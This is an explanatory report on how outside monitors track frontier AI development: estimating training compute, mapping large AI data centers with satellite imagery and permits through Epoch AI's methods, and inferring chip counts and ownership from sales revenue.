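# Tracking frontier AI development: data centers, developers and large training runs

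## What would a monitor of frontier AI need to know, and why?

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. These developers publish a fair amount about the models they release, but much less about how many processors they used to train them and for how long, what they are training now, and which finished models they have not released. A monitor of frontier AI is an institution that tries to find out these things from outside. Its main tool is open-source intelligence, which is analysis based only on material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, building permits, company accounts and technical papers.

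Before ChatGPT was released, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build a standing capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, and to track how these change over time. Most of their examples concerned systems already in use, such as facial recognition that works worse for some groups than for others. But they also suggested watching where developers use large amounts of computing power, as an early warning of who is about to build a highly capable system. They proposed a pilot project on who controls the talent, computing power and data.

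They predicted that if governments did nothing, the information gap between state and industry would widen, and policymakers would be surprised by new systems and then legislate in a hurry. At least the prediction of surprise has come true. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm over the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, led the White House to explore AI talks with China within weeks, though it had previously shown little interest in them.

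### Chips, training runs and units

An AI chip is a processor made for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. A cluster is a set of these chips networked so they can work on one task. An AI data center is a building that houses AI chips, or several such buildings near each other with the same owner or operator.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer passes data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, usually follows. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or do tasks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the training of a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run a copy of it. But inference happens many millions of times, and Sastry, Heim and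 colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that it already took up most of the world's AI computing. A monitor therefore can't assume that a busy data center is training a model.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation and measures work done, as kilometers measure distance. FLOP/s is operations per second and measures speed. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data, and the share they do achieve is the utilization. Take 10,000 H100s at 35% utilization for 30 days:

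10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Sastry and colleagues cite an outside estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same cluster would need about 67 days to do that much computation.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both units. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of work, and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, a measure of speed. The cluster in the example has a tenth of the reportable speed and would need about eleven months to do the reportable amount of work.

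The estimate depends on the assumed utilization. At 20% the month's total drops to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 1.3 × 10²⁵. It also depends on numerical precision, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. The H100-equivalent, the common unit for measuring mixed sets of chips, therefore has to specify a precision, and it uses peak 8-bit speed.

### From the chip to the decision

A monitor follows a chain from the manufacture of chips to their delivery to a site, the site's owner, the chips' user, the training run, the resulting model, and finally the developer's decision to release that model or hold it back.

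Some information is lost at each link in the chain from chips to training runs. A monitor can estimate from a chip maker's sales how many chips exist, but not where they all went, and smuggled chips may leave no formal record. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development ran on chips that developers rented from cloud companies, so finding a data center does not show who uses it. Even if the monitor knows the user, the chips could be training a model or serving customers.

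A finished training run does not always lead to a public model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release, the Los Angeles Times reported, and outsiders knew of the model because Anthropic had announced it. Another developer could use such a model internally without announcing it. Sastry and colleagues point out that internal use can carry more severe risks than public release if security is poor, because a model used internally is closer to private code and to its own weights.

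That leaves five things to track: sites, chips, developers, training runs, and attitudes to risk. Public data, such as the research institute Epoch AI's database of data centers, already covers part of the physical side. Attitudes to risk belong on the list because people make the final choice. Two developers with identical clusters and equally capable models can differ on how long to test, whether to release, and what would make them stop.

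### Why start with the hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing power the easiest of these to govern.

Computing hardware at this scale is detectable. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 10,000 chips in the example need about 13 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Frontier clusters are larger and also need large buildings, cooling equipment and permits.

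Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot occupy the same chip at once. This matters less to a monitor, which controls nothing, than to the governments that read its findings, because they can enforce rules about chips but mostly cannot enforce rules about published ideas. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a model's weights once they are published. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

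A monitor can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory. There is no comparable way to count talent, and citation statistics are a poor stand-in.

Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC depends on, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs. Those shares are several years old, but Barnett still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated in 2026.

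Even data centers can be hard to track. An operator could put one underground or inside another industrial facility. Most large data centers hold ordinary servers, so a big building with a big power line is only weak evidence of AI development. Sastry and colleagues consider open-source intelligence good enough for a rough sense of who has a lot of computing power, but insufficient on its own for anything more precise.

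### Does hardware still predict capability?

The standing objection is that the link between hardware and capability keeps weakening, because better algorithms reach the same result with less computation. Barnett reports estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or eleven months on 10,000 H100s. At the low end of that range, 3,300 H100s could train a matching model in the same time a year later. At the high end, about 170 could, which is 21 servers in one room. A monitor that finds every cluster above 1,000 chips would detect the 3,300 but miss the 170, and nobody knows which end of the range is closer to the truth.

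Training is also no longer the only way to increase capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways around a training threshold. A developer can use more computation at inference, by letting the model reason at length or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. It can also distill a large model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model for what is typically less than 1% of the cost of pre-training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that monitoring large-scale inference has a weakness too, because highly capable inference needs less hardware as efficiency improves. A detector calibrated to today's hardware footprint will therefore miss the smaller footprints of the future.

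Limiting hardware would probably not stop the erosion either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on computing power would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The usual reply, made by Sastry and colleagues, is that although matching last year's best model gets cheaper, building this year's gets more expensive because developers use both better algorithms and more chips. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. On this view, the most capable models will keep coming from the few organizations with the most hardware, as long as scaling keeps improving models. Barnett similarly argues that if reaching a dangerous level of capability takes a great deal of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which are easier to monitor.

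Hardware also limits how much computation anyone can do. Even at an impossible 100% utilization, 10,000 H100s can do no more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit work in 30 days, too little to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run. But an outsider cannot see how much capability a developer's private algorithms get out of each FLOP. Tracking hardware therefore seems reliable for identifying who could be at the frontier, but weak for identifying who could match last year's frontier. It is weaker still for specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, so a monitor of large clusters would not have noticed it.

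Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, sees the erosion as a reason to hurry. *The Closing Window* asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to, and how they might lose that ability. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Each makes the other worse, because better algorithms reduce the number of hidden chips a developer would need. There may be no visible point of no return, so Barnett recommends that governments start locating existing chips now. Slowing or steering development would require largely the same information as halting it, so readers can accept this part of the argument without favoring a halt.

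### Who needs the answers

Regulators, among others, need to know how much compute large training runs use, because several reporting laws attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount. These laws work only if someone can tell which runs have exceeded the threshold and whether it is still set at the right level. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

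Export policy depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule exists because a chip and its user can be in different countries. A licence application can document a delivery, but it is a poor guide to who rents the chips two years later, and exempt companies presumably don't file one.

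International agreements are at an earlier stage. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analyst Paul Triolo observes that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). A more binding agreement does not look close. At the Asia-Pacific summit that month, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (transcript in The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',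 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

The 2026 calls to pace frontier development, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, create another need for monitoring. A developer or state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so it will want to know whether its rivals are slowing too.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring, or learning what is happening, requires less certainty than verification, which means proving that someone complies with a rule to a standard that a suspicious rival will accept. A monitor can usefully report that a site probably holds 80,000 to 120,000 chips and that a certain developer probably uses them. But that estimate could not verify compliance with a treaty limit of 100,000 chips, because the true number could be above or below the limit.

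Barnett shows that a state might honestly track every AI chip on its territory and still be unable to convince others that it had, because some of the chips may sit in military facilities that it will not open. Hardware evidence cannot verify some promises at all. For example, Bessent said after the November summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Counting chips could not show whether either side keeps that promise.

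Verifying a rule about chips or training runs would require the inspected party to cooperate by accepting monitoring devices on its hardware, admitting inspectors or, as a last resort, keeping its chips switched off while a rival's inspectors watch. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections despite deep mistrust, as evidence that states can agree to such measures. Satellite images, power data and supply records might provide some of the information needed about sites that a state will not open. They would also help inspectors decide where to start. If a government declares forty sites and outsiders have already mapped forty-three, inspectors could visit the three undeclared sites first.

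## Where are the large AI data centers, and how much computing power do they hold?

Epoch AI's database is probably the most detailed public map of AI data centers. At the end of November 2026, it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Each entry includes estimates of the site's power, computing capacity and cost, and a dated history of its construction.

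Companies publish few of these figures, and the published ones can be out of date or optimistic. The analysts therefore find a site, confirm from its equipment that it is a data center, estimate its power from the cooling, and convert the power into a number of chips. A reader can redo the conversions with multiplication and division, but it is hard to know which values to use.

### Finding the sites

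Epoch AI's analysts find leads on data centers in company announcements, news reports, third-party databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. Often a lead gives only a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When the images don't help, they use AI tools to look for a document that gives an address, such as a permit application.

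An older dataset of more than 500 GPU clusters, which Epoch AI has since retired, relied almost entirely on what owners and journalists had written. Its compilers ran automated searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract cluster names, and looked up each cluster by hand. Under Epoch AI's rules, a cluster qualified if its peak performance was at least 1% of that of the largest cluster known when it went live. For systems after 2024, the minimum was the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The dataset could not include clusters that nobody had written about, and the compilers had little way to check owners' figures.

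Announcements are an especially poor guide to capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers of more than 100 megawatts (MW), and that about a quarter of the total planned power will end up in active use. The newer database therefore includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and sites that will stay below roughly 100 MW, although the size threshold is lower outside the United States.

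Plans can change even after construction starts. OpenAI intended to expand its Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW but then moved the planned expansion elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site instead. A tally based on announcements might have counted that site twice, once for each company.

### Recognizing a data center from above

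A large flat-roofed building could be a warehouse or a factory. Analysts look for three kinds of equipment around it:

- **Cooling units** are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually beside the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators** are plain rectangular units in a row along the building, usually diesel-powered and sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation** in the United States is typically a gray slab with transformers and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, though cables still come out.

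None of these signs is conclusive alone, since factories have substations too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters across, small enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Identifying the equipment requires pixels of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or better. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. That is affordable for a few dozen important sites but not for searching a continent, and according to the study, imagery probably cannot reliably find data centers from scratch.

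Some designs also lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same space.

Permits cover some of what the images miss. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacities. Applications can also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Backup capacity is often close to a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below that, so adding up the generators' capacities would underestimate those sites' demand. Some local governments don't put permits online.

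### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. The capacity of that equipment therefore indicates how much power the operator expects the chips to draw. Epoch AI's analysts collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. They then use two formulas, given in Epoch AI's methodology:

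IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling system has to remove along with the heat from the computers. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. The default is 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Ordinary PUE is usually a little lower because it is an average over time, which includes cooler days that need less cooling.

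A satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in *Colossus 2* that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI.

Published power figures can refer to either IT power or facility power, and developers don't report this consistently. The 1.4 GW reported for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, is IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Comparing the 1.4 GW with another site's facility power would understate Shackelford's power by about 30%.

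### From megawatts to chips

If the number and type of chips are already known, the calculation can start there and serve as a check on the cooling model:

IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead

The server power per chip includes a share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every chip type. Estimates based on chip counts are more reliable than estimates based on cooling fans, but chip counts are harder to get.

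Usually the analysts have to go the other way:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here chip power is the rated power of the AI chip alone. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. Every watt of chip therefore needs another 0.74 watts of other computing equipment. The analysts then convert the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e):

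Performance = chip quantity × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. The data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic and that most training doesn't use. Nvidia normally quotes speeds with sparsity, so a reader who misses this can overestimate a site's capacity by a factor of two.

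Nvidia's product names can also lead readers to double a GPU count by mistake. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but the industry often uses "GB200" for a single GPU. Power figures can show which meaning is intended. SpaceX's S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors using about 210 MW. That is 1.9 kilowatts (kW) per processor, a plausible figure for one GPU and its share of the server. If each processor were a pair of GPUs, each GPU would average 0.95 kW, less than the roughly 1.2 kW the chip alone needs. Epoch AI therefore counts 110,000 GPUs and lists 278,000 H100e.

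All of this assumes that the analysts know which chips a data center uses. They often infer this from the site's owner and opening date, using separate estimates of which companies bought which chips and assuming that chips go into service a quarter after their sale. For instance, they assume that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two generations of Google's TPU.

### Stargate Abilene, worked through

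Abilene has eight buildings of similar size. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI has six sources for its power, some of them direct reports and others outputs of the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. After comparing them, the analysts settled on 147 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and about 1.2 kW per chip, the calculation for one building is:

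147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

105,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 50,300 GPUs

50,300 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 127,000 H100e

The chip speed in the last line is calculated from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which lists the last two buildings as adding 100,800 GPUs, or 255,000 H100 equivalents. Each GPU therefore counts as about 2.53 H100s, or 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A data sheet that quotes speed with sparsity would show about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

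Statements from Crusoe and Oracle support the result. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 GPUs per building, and on September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, within 2% of the 105 MW above. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now uses 103 MW per building, for a site total of 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e.

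The analysts already had Crusoe's figures when they chose 147 MW from the range, so the close agreement is weaker evidence for their method than it would otherwise be. Without those figures, an outsider could have defended any number in the range. At 139 MW, the same steps give about 47,600 GPUs and 120,000 H100e per building, and at 190 MW they give about 65,000 GPUs and 164,000 H100e. The whole site would then hold between 0.96 and 1.3 million H100e, and even the low end would place Abilene among the largest data centers in the world.

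It is harder to determine when a data center building starts operating than how large it is. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of Abilene's buildings were probably operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which is the capacity of two buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in the March satellite image, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. An observer can't tell from outside whether the racks are full, and in this case the mistake doubled the estimate of the site's operating capacity. The timeline now shows Buildings 3 and 4 opening in late May.

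Buildings 7 and 8, which make up a quarter of Abilene's listed capacity, have a similar problem. Oracle gave no opening date for them, so Epoch AI extrapolated. In March, Building 8 looked about as finished as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed it would also open seven months later, on November 1. But Building 3 took seven months only if it opened in April, and Epoch AI's own timeline puts its opening in late May. Allowing an eighth month would move Building 8's opening to late November.

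### How accurate are the estimates?

The closest match between the cooling model and an official document comes from Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The model predicted a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from the site's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals 211.7 MW by standard industry conversions, less than 1% above the model's prediction.

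However, the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. Estimating the chips' power draw from that figure can still introduce a large error. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts IT power at 79 MW per building. If the seven towers serve a single building, as the published image suggests, their capacity is more than two and a half times that.

In other cases the analysts had a reference value for a site, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of those values. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's methodology, the errors were larger before the analysts used the reference data to tune the model. Its errors are therefore probably larger at new sites.

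Epoch AI expects a site's true IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate in 80% of cases. For a site listed at 500 MW, that range is about 360 to 700 MW, and one site in five should fall outside its range. Equipment specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how hard the operator runs the cooling, but the analysts have not seen errors that large in practice.

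Misidentifying the equipment has caused a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a 50% error from the same cause. The part of the site running by April 2026 holds about 450,000 H100e, according to a table by Epoch AI. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that would take about 360 MW, a quarter of the mistaken estimate.

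An error in the assumed chip type can distort an estimate of computing power just as much without changing the estimate of electrical power. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of Google's five existing and planned buildings in Omaha. The first, which opened in 2024, holds an estimated 40,000 H100e, and the third, from 2026, holds about 111,000. The fifth should hold about 400,000 in 2028 because Google will presumably fill it with much newer chips. For a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, Epoch AI's changelog records that a revision of the assumed chip mix on November 6, 2026 cut estimated capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while estimated power fell by only 1%.

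Forecasts add the risk of delay. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted when several sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Applying the default PUE values to the institute's later estimates shows how the predictions fared:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | about March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | between April and June |
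| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | about 0.8 GW at the end of November |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | November |

All four were at least two months late. The forecast of Colossus 2's computing capacity in 2026 was more accurate, at 1.4 million H100e against a November estimate of 1.475 million. For planning, it seems reasonable to trust the projected size of a site under construction more than its projected opening date, and to add several months to that date.

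### Checking what companies claim

Imagery can be useful even without a chip count. For example, the Federation of American Scientists used it to check public claims at two sites.

The data center company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and freshly disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and steelwork was still going up in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", according to the study. The schedule had also slipped. Khazna had promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December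 2026 as the date for the initial phase alone.

A press report describes a similar gap at Colossus 2. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" in January 2026, while imagery suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI lists 239 MW of IT power for that month.

The study's other case is the original Colossus data center, also in Memphis, which has three substations around it. The local utility had published a satellite image that labeled one substation as 8 MW and another, then still planned, as 150 MW. The third looked about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it could supply about the same power. This matched the utility's May 2025 announcement that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW once a new substation was ready. Without the utility's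 label on the 150 MW substation, the image would have shown only that the third substation was large.

Counting gas turbines at Colossus required less inference. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. Because turbines are large and stand outdoors, anyone with a good image could check compliance by comparing the count with the number on the permit.

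A count goes out of date quickly if a company keeps adding machines. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2, believing there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and the data firm Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

### Can satellite images measure computing power?

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from a picture of a roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, however, satellite images can be used to independently verify construction and visible equipment and to support broad estimates of capacity, even though they cannot show GPUs.

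The reply concedes much of the argument, but Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power capacity. Estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.4 are good enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 1,000 MW one, and in 2024 outsiders had no published method for doing this from fan counts. Their doubts about chips still hold. Outsiders infer the type of chip from sales records, company filings and guesses about delivery dates, and at Omaha the type makes a tenfold difference in computing power between buildings with equal electrical capacity.

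Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could draw, but Epoch AI says that average use is typically 60–80% of capacity. Thermal images might help analysts estimate actual use. Epoch AI already uses some taken by drones, and the satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-meter resolution in March 2026. However, the Federation of American Scientists study lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

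### How much of the world the map covers

The retired list of GPU clusters covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. The new database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15% of the total delivered worldwide. It was no more complete than the old list, but it had much better evidence for each site.

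Coverage then grew quickly. Cottier (2026) estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that it had reached 26% at the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites by September. On December 3 it was 46%. The analysts had added about a dozen sites since September, but this raised coverage by only two percentage points, presumably because most of the largest sites were already on the list and the world total kept growing.

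The 46% coverage estimate has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the unlisted share could be as little as a fifth of the world's AI computing power or as much as 70%. To calculate coverage, the analysts estimate the world total from chip sales, and any error in that total carries over. Much of the missing computing power is probably in ordinary facilities, such as data centers below 100 MW, which attract less press attention and could together hold a lot of chips.

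### The largest sites

These were the five largest known sites at the end of November 2026, by IT power. The last column divides computing capacity by power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
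| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because it performs fewer 8-bit operations per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the original Colossus had 340 MW and 276,000 H100e in June, which is no longer nearly enough to make the list.

Positions in the ranking can change within days. An edition of the same Epoch AI page from only days earlier had New Carlisle first by power and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, with Prometheus outside the top five. The ranking also depends on what counts as one data center. The database generally groups buildings together only if they are within about 10 km of each other. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own satellite-based estimates, puts Google's clusters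 around Omaha and Columbus at the top and New Carlisle fourth. Grouping neighboring campuses differently may explain much of this discrepancy.

The growth of the largest data centers is clearer than their ranking. In August 2024, the largest known site was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Cottier finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since then. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Better chips account for the difference. If both rates are right, computing capacity per megawatt at record-holding sites doubles roughly every two years.

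The computing power of the largest site may not keep doubling every seven months. At that pace, starting from Colossus 2's current size, the largest site would need about 4 million H100e by October 2027. Epoch AI's June projections put the largest site at that date, Google's Goodnight, at about 2.0 million. Gigawatt sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to build, so few projects that have not broken ground could still make up the shortfall. At the end of October, Epoch AI also cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, one of the larger upcoming sites, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e.

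## Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

More than half of the world's AI computing power is at sites that Epoch AI has not mapped. Analysts can also estimate computing power from chip sales. Only a few companies sell the chips, and most have to report their revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a rough number of chips sold. It is harder to find out who bought the chips, and harder still to find out who runs them.

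### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reported $89 billion of data center revenue for the quarter ending July 26, 2026. The table converts that revenue into a number of chips using Epoch AI's method. The method's published price estimates stop in late 2025, so the calculation assumes that prices have not changed since then. It also assumes that every chip sold was a GB300, Nvidia's main product at the time.

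| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from computing (the rest is networking) | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Share of computing revenue from hardware | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Hardware revenue | $67.6bn | $71.2bn | $74.9bn |
| Price per GPU | $49,000 | $43,000 | $38,000 |
| GPUs sold | 1.38 million | 1.66 million | 1.97 million |
| H100e, at 2.53 per GPU | 3.5 million | 4.2 million | 5.0 million |

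The price range changes the result most, by 29%, while the other two ranges together change it by about 10%. Nvidia doesn't publish prices, so the analysts estimate them from press reports and bank research. For example, HSBC put a rack of 72 GB300s at about $3 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, so the price per GPU in the table is lower than Apple's price divided by 72.

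The product mix matters less, at least within one generation. If a quarter of the hardware revenue came from the older and cheaper GB200, the number of GPUs would rise by only 4%. Sales of the much older H200 would distort the result more, because buyers pay roughly $26,000 per H100e for the H200 and $17,000 for the GB300.

The central estimate may be too low. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales at 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If Nvidia's sales had grown at that rate, it would have sold about 5 million H100e in the quarter to July, the top of the range. Either its prices per GPU have fallen or it has grown more slowly than its competitors.

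Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to test the method. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs, excluding sales to China. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 7% too low in H100e. That seems very close, but the test was not fully independent, because the analysts had already raised some of their Hopper prices in light of Huang's numbers.

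Other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings and divides it by an estimated production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' shipment estimates. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. In most of the report's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

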